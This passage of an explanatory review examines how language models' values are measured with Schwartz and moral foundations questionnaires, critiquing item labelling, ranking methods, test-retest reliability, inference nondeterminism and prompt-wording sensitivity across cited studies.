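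Response habits are a further problem. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types, and one of them, with 24.4 per cent of the sample, scores low on all ten values. That would have been impossible if each respondent's scores had been centred on their own mean. This type may consist largely of people who avoid the top of the scale. The type closest to most of the leading models, with 10.5 per cent of the sample, scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, possibly in part because its members tend to give high answers in general.

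### A test of the mapping

The paper's main table lists the "top-3 dominant" values in columns headed "Rank 1" to "Rank 3". For the human types, the paper defines these as the values with the highest mean scores. The columns are therefore meant to show priorities, and readers can check them against rankings from Schwartz's own questionnaires.

The table's ranking for people fails the check. It puts universalism first for humanity, power second and conformity third. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations on the Schwartz Value Survey. Benevolence came first, self-direction and universalism tied for second, and power came last. Power was also last among schoolteachers from 56 nations and students from 54. In 83 per cent of the samples, the order of values correlated at 0.80 or more with the overall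 order. These data are older than wave 7, but a change in human values large enough to lift power from tenth place to second would surely have shown up elsewhere.

The models' rankings disagree in a similar way. The table below compares them with results from six models that answered Schwartz's portraits under neutral prompts. Some disagreement is expected because the versions differ.

| Respondent | Top three from World Values Survey items | Top three on Schwartz's own instruments |
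|---|---|---|
| People | Universalism, power, conformity | Benevolence, then self-direction and universalism (tied) |
| GPT | GPT-5: stimulation, hedonism, universalism | GPT-5.2: security, universalism, benevolence |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.6: stimulation, achievement, conformity | Claude 4.5: benevolence first, universalism and security behind it |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: universalism, hedonism, benevolence | Gemini 3: benevolence first, universalism and security behind it |
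| DeepSeek | Chat: stimulation, self-direction, achievement | V3.2: benevolence first, universalism and security behind it |

Stimulation is among the top three values for eleven of the twelve closed models in the paper's table, hedonism for seven, and benevolence for only one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the portraits, hedonism ranked ninth of ten for every model. New versions alone seem unlikely to explain such a reversal at four companies.

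The labels are a more likely cause. The paper's example is the item on the importance of friends, which all five labelling models assigned to stimulation and conformity. Zhang and colleagues treat the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence. But Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for the welfare of people close to oneself, which would include friends. Under the paper's labels, a model that rates friends "very important" gets the maximum score on that item for stimulation (seeking excitement) and nothing for benevolence.

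How survey items are assigned to values can change which value ranks first. In an invented example, a model scores 1.00 for friends, 0.66 for family and 0.66 for leisure. If friends and family count towards benevolence and leisure towards stimulation, benevolence averages 0.83 and stimulation 0.66. If friends count towards stimulation instead, the same answers give stimulation 0.83 and benevolence 0.66.

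Some scores may also depend on very few items. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to change the values of two small models by prompting and training. The reported shifts in the power score include 0.165, 0.335, 0.495 and 0.835, which are what averaging two four-option items would produce. If the power score in the main analysis also depends on only two of the 242 items, a single question could decide where power ranks.

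The paper's text and table also describe the human types differently. The text describes the largest type, 37.1 per cent of respondents, as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the table lists its top values as power, universalism and conformity. The type called "Driven Achiever" has a similar mismatch. Some of the rank columns may therefore contain errors, which would be a separate problem from the labels.

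### Which conclusions depend on the weights

Any questionnaire depends partly on its authors' choice of items. For example, a portrait of someone who wants to be rich may put people off more than a gentler description of ambition would, lowering the rank of power. But Schwartz and his colleagues checked in 47 cultures that people's answers to the items for each value correlate, and other researchers found that the resulting scores relate to behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation. The labels in Zhang and colleagues' study are based on agreement among five language models, which may share misreadings.

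One safeguard is to compare models' labels with those of human annotators. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used models to assign World Values Survey items, with a plus or minus sign, to moral foundations (broad categories of moral concern such as care and equality). Three people then labelled 40 of the items without seeing the models' labels. Their agreement with the models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.54, 0.71 and 0.74. This agreement is respectable, but it only shows that people and models label the items similarly, and the resulting scores could still rank the values incorrectly.

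This problem affects comparisons between respondents less than rankings within one respondent. If the items labelled "stimulation" are easy to agree with, everyone's stimulation score goes up, and the difference between a model and a person stays roughly the same. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models answer differently from people can therefore hold even if the labels are poor, although the name given to the difference may be wrong. Poor labels would, however, leave the claim that GPT-5 puts stimulation first unsupported. Schwartz and Bardi similarly recommend interpreting a human group's priorities by comparing them with the average across cultures.

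Researchers could test such a mapping on people with the survey's own data. The IHSN catalogue entries *World Values Survey 2005-2009, Wave 5* (2021) and *World Values Survey 2010-2014, Wave 6* (2021) show that both waves included portraits from Schwartz's questionnaire, among them the one about being rich. Liu and colleagues found 75 opinion questions that appear in waves 5, 6 and 7. Researchers could score those questions with the proposed weights and compare the results with the same people's answers to the portraits. If the weights put power second for respondents who reject the portrait of the rich man, they would need correcting before anyone used them on a model.

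## Moral foundations questionnaires

Moral foundations questionnaires ask people what matters to them when they judge right and wrong. They are narrower than Schwartz's questionnaires, with nothing on pleasure or personal success. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the underlying theory in 2004 to explain why moral judgements vary so much between cultures and yet have recurring themes. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few basic moral intuitions, called foundations, and each culture builds its own morality on them.

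### The foundations and the dispute over them

The original theory had five foundations. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split one of them in two, so the two versions of the questionnaire measure different sets of foundations.

| Foundation | Concern | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional harm to others | Yes | Yes |
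| Fairness | Justice, rights and fair treatment | Yes | Split into the next two |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | No | Yes |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit or contribution | No | Yes |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group against others | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | Yes | Yes |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Yes | Yes |

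Psychologists call care and fairness the individualising foundations because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the other three.

Haidt and his colleagues never insisted that there were exactly five moral foundations. Critics objected that the theory left out concern about inequality, and others argued that rewarding people in proportion to their contribution was a separate moral concern. A single fairness score doesn't distinguish someone who wants equal shares from someone who wants the harder worker to get more. *All Things Being Equal*, a study of about 3,000 American adults, found that both concerns were distinct from the original foundations. Other researchers add liberty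 as a foundation.

The first questionnaire may also not measure five separate things. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* supported five foundations in 30 societies, using a short form of the questionnaire. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) But Atari and colleagues cite a study of 27 countries in which the short form did not work well enough to compare scores across countries, and a British study that suggested just two dimensions, compassion and traditionalism. If the British study is right, the answers may not justify ranking loyalty and authority separately.

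### The two questionnaires

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, in two parts:

- **Relevance.** Fifteen items ask how relevant a consideration is to the respondent's judgements of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One authority item is "Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for authority".
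- **Agreement.** Fifteen items are statements that respondents rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One care item is "It can never be right to kill a human being".

Two further questions catch people who aren't paying attention, for instance by asking whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong. The score for each foundation is the sum of its six answers, from 0 to 30. Some studies report the mean instead, from 0 to 5. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity.

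The second version has 36 items, again six per foundation. Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format because it lowered internal consistency and because some researchers used only that half of the form. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 across 19 nations. The first version often falls below 0.70, especially in diverse samples.

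Both versions contain questions that fit a language model badly. The first asks respondents whether they are proud of their country's history and whether they would obey a commanding officer's orders as a soldier. A model's low loyalty score may partly reflect that it has no country, much as a low achievement score on Schwartz's portraits can reflect that it denies having ambitions. The second version may fit even worse. Many of its candidate items were deliberately written about emotional reactions, because the theory treats moral judgement as fast and intuitive, but many chatbots deny having emotions.

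Researchers should also check which foundations a study refers to. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the second version of the questionnaire but lists its foundations as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, which differ from the six that Atari and colleagues defined.

### Reading a ranking from a foundation profile

Moral foundations theory, unlike Schwartz's theory, doesn't treat any of its categories as opposites. Someone can consider cruelty, cheating, betrayal, disobedience and degradation all very wrong. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that conservatives tend to consider every foundation important.

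*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports correlations between foundation scores for 1,282 Norwegians. All were positive, from 0.64 to 0.67 between the three binding foundations and from 0.08 to 0.37 between the binding and individualising foundations. The correlations give no sign that the foundations conflict. They don't prove that the foundations reinforce each other either, because a general habit of giving high answers would raise all of the correlations.

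A researcher can still sort the five scores. The example below uses invented totals for two imaginary models.

| Foundation | Model C: total | Centred | Model D: total | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 28 | 2 | 18 | 9.2 |
| Fairness | 27 | 1 | 14 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 26 | 0 | 6 | −2.8 |
| Authority | 25 | −1 | 4 | −4.8 |
| Purity | 24 | −2 | 2 | −6.8 |

C and D rank the foundations in the same order, but their ratings are very different. C gives purity an average of 4 out of 5, while D rates it as almost irrelevant. C's averages are also so close together that a few changed answers could reorder its whole list.

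The scoring instructions here do not include centring, which is standard for Schwartz's questionnaires. In this example centring would be misleading, because it makes D look more concerned with fairness than C (5.2 against 1), although C's fairness total is nearly twice as high. Without centring, however, there is no way to tell whether C has strong moral convictions or just tends to give high ratings.

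As with Schwartz's values, a foundation can rank high without scoring high by human standards. A respondent who scores 16 on loyalty and 15 on purity ranks loyalty higher, but compared with the average moderate American, their loyalty score is the same and their purity score is 2.4 points higher.

### GPT-3 and PaLM

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the first version of the questionnaire to Google's PaLM and several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. These models are long obsolete, but other studies followed the same pattern. The researchers asked each question 50 times, restarting the prompt each time, and kept the most common answer. The models needed an example to copy, so the prompt included a meaningless one, such as rating "The sky is blue" as very relevant. The researchers varied that rating to avoid biasing the result.

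Abdulhai and colleagues compared each model with a group of people by adding up the differences between the model's and the group's mean scores on the five foundations. DaVinci2, a large version of GPT-3, was 1.23 points from the conservatives in an anonymous online sample, 1.48 from the moderates and 4.03 from the liberals. Most of the other models were also closest to a conservative group. The researchers suggest that the training data may have had a slight conservative bias.

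DaVinci2 may have resembled conservatives because its answers varied less across the five foundations than a liberal's do. Conservatives give the foundations fairly similar weight, so any respondent whose answers vary little between them will resemble conservatives. A respondent who answered 3 to every question would be 2.27 points from the form's average for moderate Americans, while DaVinci2 was 2.98 points from the American moderates in the study. The comparison is rough because the two human samples differ, but a model needn't have any political views to get a score like DaVinci2's.

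Abdulhai and colleagues also placed 50 random dialogues from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's scores for fairness and loyalty barely changed, while those for care and authority changed more. PaLM's scores were more stable overall. Other studies found that a model's profile changes with the language of the questionnaire (*One Model, Many Morals* (2025)) and with an assigned persona (*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025)).

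In their last experiment, the researchers looked for prompts that raised each foundation score, added them to a conversation with a charity worker and recorded how much DaVinci2 offered to give. With the loyalty prompt, "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", it offered about $145 on average, compared with $93 with no prompt. This experiment is sometimes taken as evidence that foundation scores predict behaviour, although the care prompt, "You do not like to cause harm", slightly lowered the offer, to $88.

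This shows that a prompt can change both the scores and the donations, but not that a model's scores without such a prompt predict what it will do. A sentence about self-sacrifice could well encourage giving directly, whatever its effect on the loyalty score. The results are also hard to reconcile with each other, because telling the model that it was politically conservative cut the average donation to $24, even though conservatives are supposed to score high on loyalty.

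### Principles and cases

The relevance items are abstract, but answers to them can be checked against judgments of particular acts. Each of the Moral Foundations Vignettes briefly describes someone violating one foundation, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Respondents rate how wrong the act is.

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave both instruments to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. (They also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which didn't produce valid results.) Within each instrument, both models were reasonably consistent by human standards. But the foundations that a model endorsed in the abstract on one instrument did not match its judgements of the corresponding violations on the other, which Nunes and colleagues call hypocrisy. A later paper by Jung and colleagues summarises the study as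 finding reasonable validity but low reliability, which is nearly the reverse of what it found.

"Hypocrisy" is a strong word for this conflict, because both instruments collect ratings and neither model had to act on anything. The conflict is between two kinds of statement. The vignettes also differ in how shocking they are. In one purity vignette, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, while in one authority vignette, a girl takes the car after her curfew. Someone who cares more about authority than purity might still think the first is worse. Even so, researchers shouldn't expect the vignettes to rank a model's foundations in the same order as the questionnaire.

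In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 vignettes to 21 later models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly, with the largest gap on loyalty. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. This looks like the opposite of GPT-3's supposed conservatism, but the two studies used different instruments, so comparing them can't show that models changed over time.

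Kirgis also checked whether the scores had the structure the theory predicts. The three binding foundations were correlated with one another across models, as predicted. But care and fairness were not strongly correlated, and care was strongly correlated with authority and purity. Kirgis guesses that every company trains its models to avoid anything toxic, in which case the care score would partly measure that training.

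### Seventeen models and three tests

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the first questionnaire in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They tested 17 models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, fourteen open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. Alongside the moral foundations questionnaire, they used the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items) and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items). Each model answered each item separately, in five runs.

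The researchers then rephrased the items, reversed the order of the answer options, or ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:", and counted how many answers stayed the same after each change. The shares of unchanged answers below are averages of their published figures over the 17 models, with the range across models for the moral foundations questionnaire.

| Change | Moral foundations | Sexism | Racism |
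|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased items | 0.63 (0.41–0.85) | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Reversed answer options | 0.58 (0.40–0.72) | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Different punctuation | 0.88 (0.61–0.97) | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The models' inconsistency under rephrasing is less serious than it looks. Jung and colleagues gave both the original and reworded questions to 144 Americans, and every model's consistency on the moral foundations questionnaire was within the human range. This is a lenient standard because it only rules out extreme outliers. Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. For example, "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential", which is much easier to agree with.

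Reversing the order of the options doesn't change their meaning, so it shouldn't change the answers, but about four in ten answers on the moral foundations questionnaire changed. Some small models may have been choosing by position. Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers to the racism test when the punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed, which is what would happen if it always picked the same place in the list.

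These figures count changes in single answers, so they don't show how often the ranking of the foundations changed. Each foundation score averages six answers, so some changes will cancel out. But the remaining changes could easily reorder the foundations if a model's scores are as close together as model C's.

#### Correlations between the tests

To check convergent validity, the researchers tested whether scores on different tests were related in the way that theory and studies of people predict, and found that they were. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). On the moral foundations questionnaire, models that scored higher on authority also scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection (0.43), and models that scored higher on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37).

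None of the three correlations is statistically significant. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to pass the usual two-sided test. Many of the models are also closely related, so there are fewer than 17 independent cases.

#### Scores and behaviour

The last test compared scores with behaviour in ordinary tasks. For sexism, models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. In both cases, models with less prejudiced scores tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, showed a much larger racial gap in its recommendations than the 7B version. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

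For morality, models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, each tied to one foundation. In one, Julia must decide whether to tell colleagues about an event her boss has excluded them from. Advising her to keep quiet counts as support for authority. GPT-4o classified which side each piece of advice took and agreed with human judges 88 per cent of the time. The correlations between questionnaire scores and advice were negative or weakly positive for all five foundations.

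The questionnaire failed to predict the models' advice, but the advice differed little between models. The share that supported authority ranged only from 0.23 to 0.34, and a single model's share could vary by several points between runs. Some of the scoring is also debatable. For example, reporting an underperforming colleague to a manager counts as loyalty to the group, though many people would call it disloyal. The negative results for sexism and racism are more worrying than the weak ones for morality.

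Jung and colleagues compared models with each other, one foundation at a time. Their data can't show whether a model's own ranking of the foundations matches its advice. All 16 models in this part of the study supported authority least often, and none supported any foundation more often than fairness. But the authority and purity dilemmas came from Reddit and the others from an existing dataset, and nobody checked that the dilemmas were equally hard. Testing whether the rankings match would require dilemmas that make the model choose between foundations.

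## Whether the same question gets the same answer again

A ranking is of little use if the same questionnaire produces a different one next time. With people, researchers usually check this by repeating the questionnaire after an interval such as two weeks. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) points out that, with a model, waiting does not control the prompt or the randomness in the software. Researchers therefore give the model the same questionnaire several times with the same prompt and settings, starting a new conversation each time so that it cannot see its earlier answers. The agreement between these runs is called test-retest reliability.

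High test-retest reliability doesn't guarantee the other two kinds. A model can answer "not like me" in every run to a portrait of someone who wants to be rich, yet answer "like me" to a reworded version (low parallel-forms reliability) or to a portrait about having authority over others that is meant to measure the same value (low internal consistency).

### What can change between runs

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists three sources of variation: the random sampling described earlier, numerical differences in the computation, and updates the provider doesn't announce.

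The numerical differences come from rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,010. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and on a shared service that order can depend on other people's requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process many users' prompts together in a batch, and that the software may add the numbers differently when the batch size changes. The effect is tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that it can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

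Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how model services can give varying replies even at temperature 0, because their software doesn't always add numbers in the same order. The company sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, which first diverged around the 103rd token, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). With software that always added in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. A questionnaire that asks for a single digit should rarely be affected, because the answer comes long before the 103rd token. The risk is greater for models that write out long reasoning first.

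Lin considers unannounced updates the greatest threat to reproducibility. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns that outputs may differ slightly over time and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help users track changes. Sometimes a retest is impossible because the model is no longer available. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had to leave Qwen3 235B out of one of their tests because it was unavailable after 9 October 2026.

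Some research software stores replies and returns the stored copy when it receives the same question again, which makes the model look perfectly reliable. Lin recommends turning this feature off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt.

### Perfect agreement at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation, but it doesn't show that the model has a settled priority. Suppose a model answers a self-direction item with 5 in 40 per cent of sampled runs, 2 in 30 per cent and 1 in 30 per cent, and always answers a security item with 4. At temperature 0 it returns 5 and 4 every time, so self-direction ranks first with perfect reliability. Over many sampled runs, self-direction averages 2.9, so security ranks first.

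In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin warns that the settings with the highest reliability may be the least representative of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### Repeated draws and repeated occasions

When a person repeats a questionnaire after two weeks, matching answers show that their values have lasted through two weeks of moods, arguments and news. A model's parameters stay the same until its developer changes them, so ten runs in one minute and ten runs over a month are draws from the same distribution. For this reason, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) calls its measure "generative stability" rather than "test-retest reliability".

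*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) directly compares the reliability of models' answers with that of people's. Models answered a survey 20 times as each of 30 simulated people. Their reliability ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, and 23 of 31 models scored at least 0.78, a published figure for humans. The paper concludes that most models are at least as reliable as a real respondent surveyed again. This conclusion is too generous to the models, because nothing happened to them between runs that could have changed their answers.

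Repeatability also seems to depend on the task. GPT-5.4-mini was among the least reliable models in that study, at 0.67, and *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found similar figures for it on two survey questions (0.60 and 0.77). In both studies, the model was imitating people. When Shao, Tao and colleagues had nine models answer as themselves in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini was one of the two most consistent.

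### Calculating the reliability of a profile

A value profile is reliable if the differences between values are large compared with the variation between runs. For an average over *n* runs,

reliability = V_values / (V_values + V_runs / n)

where V_values is the variance between the model's long-run scores for the different values, and V_runs is the variance of a single value's score from run to run. Suppose these are 1.0 and 0.25. One run has a reliability of 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.80. Averaging ten runs cuts the run variance to 0.025 and raises reliability to 1.0 / 1.025, or about 0.98.

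Averaging repeated answers can give reliable scores even when the individual answers are very noisy. In one test in *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated items from −10 to 10, and repeated ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of about 2.4. The averages still had a median reliability of 1.00 for morality and 0.96 for economic value.

A high reliability for the whole profile doesn't mean that every place in the ranking is reliable. For example, a model might have long-run centred scores of 0.5 for eight values and −2 for hedonism and power. The variance between these ten scores is 1.0, so with the run variance above, ten runs give a reliability of 0.98. The coefficient is high because hedonism and power consistently come last, but the other eight values are tied, so their order in any set of runs is due to chance.

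Real profiles can come close to this. GPT-5.2's scores for universalism and benevolence, mentioned earlier, were 1.90 and 1.87. If the run variance were 0.25 and the true gap were 0.03, an average of ten runs would put the two values in the wrong order about 45 per cent of the time. The gap would reach twice its standard error only after more than 2,000 runs. Reporting how often each value came first would reveal this uncertainty, which a single reliability coefficient does not show.

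Lin suggests taking 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the 95 per cent confidence interval for a score is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. Reaching ±0.2 takes about 24 runs if the variance between runs is 0.25. That precision is enough to distinguish benevolence from power in most models, but not benevolence from universalism in GPT-5.2.

### Comparing one model with another

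A reliable order of values within one model doesn't imply reliable differences between models. To find out whether model A really scores higher on benevolence than model B, the researcher has to compare the run variance with the variance between models on that one value:

reliability = V_models / (V_models + V_runs / n)

If the models have similar profiles, V_models is small. If it is 0.02 and the run variance is again 0.25, the reliability of the differences between models is 0.07 for one run and 0.44 for ten, even though each model's own profile reaches 0.98 with the same ten runs. Raising the reliability of the differences to 0.80 would take 50 runs. Models' profiles often are similar, as they were for the ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing*, and small errors can then decide which model appears to value benevolence most.

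In the worldview study, Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked eight models 42 questions about matters such as human nature and the purpose of life, ten times each. The selected answer differed between two runs of the same model on 13 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 22 per cent for runs of two different models. Runs of Claude Opus 5 differed on only 5 per cent of the questions, while runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash differed on 21 per cent, almost as much as runs of two different models typically did.

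Shao and colleagues found clearer differences. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, including the 30-item moral foundations questionnaire, five times each in Chinese and English. A classifier trained on some of the runs identified the model behind a new run 81 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. But the classifier used the answers to 157 items, most of them about personality and social attitudes. A model can be recognisable from that many answers even if its loyalty score is no different from another model's. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly overlapping profiles on most dimensions, so ranking those two on any one foundation would mean little.

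### Ten repetitions with four small models

The most detailed test of whether models repeat their answers to one of Schwartz's questionnaires used small models. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (EMNLP 2025), Du, Sun and colleagues gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the 40-item portrait questionnaire ten times. They also used 1,613 dilemmas in which the model had to choose between two values. Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of items on which the answer changed at least once in ten runs.

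In a separate task, the models wrote roughly five sentences on each portrait, again ten times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or taking no position. The last column below shows how often all ten texts took the same stance.

| Model | Flip rate, portraits | Flip rate, value chosen in dilemmas | Same stance in all ten texts, portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
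| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 34.1% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% |
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% |

The flip rate is a strict measure. If a model gives its usual answer to every item nine times out of ten, about 65 per cent of items will change at least once in ten runs. A change from 4 to 5 also counts as much as a change from 1 to 6. GLM4's flip rate of 100 per cent therefore doesn't mean that its ranking of values was random.

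Mistral's 0 per cent applies only to repeats of the same prompt. When Du and colleagues made small changes to the prompts, such as rephrasing them or adding spelling errors, Mistral again gave the same answer in all ten runs of each altered version (perfect test-retest reliability). But only about 21 per cent of those answers matched its answers to the original questions (very poor parallel-forms reliability). In free text, it was the least consistent of the four models.

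Du and colleagues suspected that the portraits produced more changes than the dilemmas because the portraits offer six options instead of two. When they expanded the dilemmas to six options, GLM4's flip rate for values rose from 0 to 56.7 per cent, which supports the idea. But Qwen's fell slightly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

They also tested whether a model kept its answer when a second copy of the same model argued for a different option over up to nine rounds. On the portraits, every model except Llama tended to change its answer after the first round. On the dilemmas, Llama was the least stable and changed its choice after one round in 91.9 per cent of cases. Some changes on the portraits were small. In the paper's example, GLM4 moved from "like me" to "somewhat like me" on a portrait about national security.

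The models' confidence ratings did not help to identify unstable answers, so a researcher has to repeat a question to find out whether its answer is stable. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 1 with every answer. On the portraits, the correlation between confidence and consistency was 0.28 for GLM4, −0.03 for Qwen and −0.36 for Llama, so Llama's more confident answers were, if anything, less stable. Mistral's answers never changed, so its correlation is undefined. During the arguments, most models' stated confidence rose as the rounds went on.

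### Retests after weeks and across versions

Few studies have repeated a value test after several weeks. The clearest example, Lee's *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), used choices instead of ratings. At temperature 0, eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, wrote short dilemmas that set one of Schwartz's values against another and then chose a side. When Lee repeated some of the questions three to four weeks later, 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of the choices were the same, depending on the model.

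That is high agreement, though repeating an answer is easier with two options than with six. The retest also covered only four of the study's seven fields, and the scenarios are not public. The paper reports results from 16 March to 10 April 2026 but lists Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 35B as first used on 9 and 10 April, so a retest of those two models three weeks later would fall outside that period.

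Lee also had each model write five versions of the same conflict. The model made the same choice in all five in only 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent if it had chosen at random. With two options, at least three of five choices must always agree, even if the model picks at random. Lee takes this agreement of at least three as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences, but the rate of full agreement is better evidence.

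Choices between security and universalism were among the least consistent. Most of these models chose those two values most often overall, and by the arithmetic above, the order is least stable where the scores are closest. Closeness in rank is therefore a more likely explanation than Lee's. Lee attributes the inconsistency to the two values being neighbours in Schwartz's theory, but they are not next to each other on Schwartz's circle.

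Shao and colleagues collected a second round of answers in June 2026, about ten weeks after the first. They also changed the prompt, so the differences could come from the new wording, updates to the models, or both.

The other retests mostly concern personality. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 a personality questionnaire every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024. The average scores showed no detectable change, even though OpenAI replaced the model with a newer version during that time. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reported that scores on four of the same five traits varied markedly over time. It relied on only a few sittings, so run-to-run variation may account for much of the difference.

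*Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) tested seven models twice, five days apart, with no updates in between. Agreement between the two rounds ranged from perfect to worse than chance. GPT-4's agreement was worse than chance on seven of 21 scales, while Llama 3 and GPT-4o were much more consistent. The paper describes this as limited stability over time, but an unchanged model would presumably have varied just as much if retested after five minutes. The prompt, "Pretend you are a human", may have added to the variation because it doesn't specify which human to imitate.

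It is hard to tell from these results how long a value ranking stays valid. In their review, Ye and colleagues conclude that models' value orientations differ between versions and between model families. Rankings from 2023, such as those by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, therefore can't show how later versions would answer. Lin says that evidence of reliability also no longer applies once a new version is released.

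## Effects of wording, answer order, response format and language

A model's answers may change if the researcher asks for its "view" instead of its "opinion", or lists the answers in the opposite order. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. Repeating a questionnaire word for word doesn't detect it, because repetition only measures how much the answers vary by chance. People are somewhat sensitive to wording and order too, so a few changed answers are to be expected. The reliability of a stated value ranking depends on how large the changes are and whether they affect some values more than others.

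### Paraphrases

A model computes the probability of each answer from every token in the prompt, including the words that only introduce the question. "State your opinion" and "How do you perceive this?" tend to appear in different kinds of text, so they may make slightly different answers more likely. If two answers are almost equally likely, a slight change is enough to change which one ranks higher.

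Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, measured the effect of wording with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. They wrote ten versions of the sentence that introduces each proposition and ran GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B at temperature 0, so random sampling should have played little part. Across the ten versions, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view".

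The overall results also varied between versions. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the test's own chart for the 2020 election, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten versions.

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, put 249 questions from the World Values Survey to six models, using eight prompts that differed in wording, layout and the order of their parts. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3 per cent of the questions. But the models ran at temperature 1, so some of the inconsistency would have appeared even with eight runs of the same prompt.

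Most of the changes were small. On 95.5 per cent of the questions, more than half of the eight answers were the most common answer or one next to it. This standard is easy to meet, because on a four-point scale a middle answer and its two neighbours cover three of the four options.

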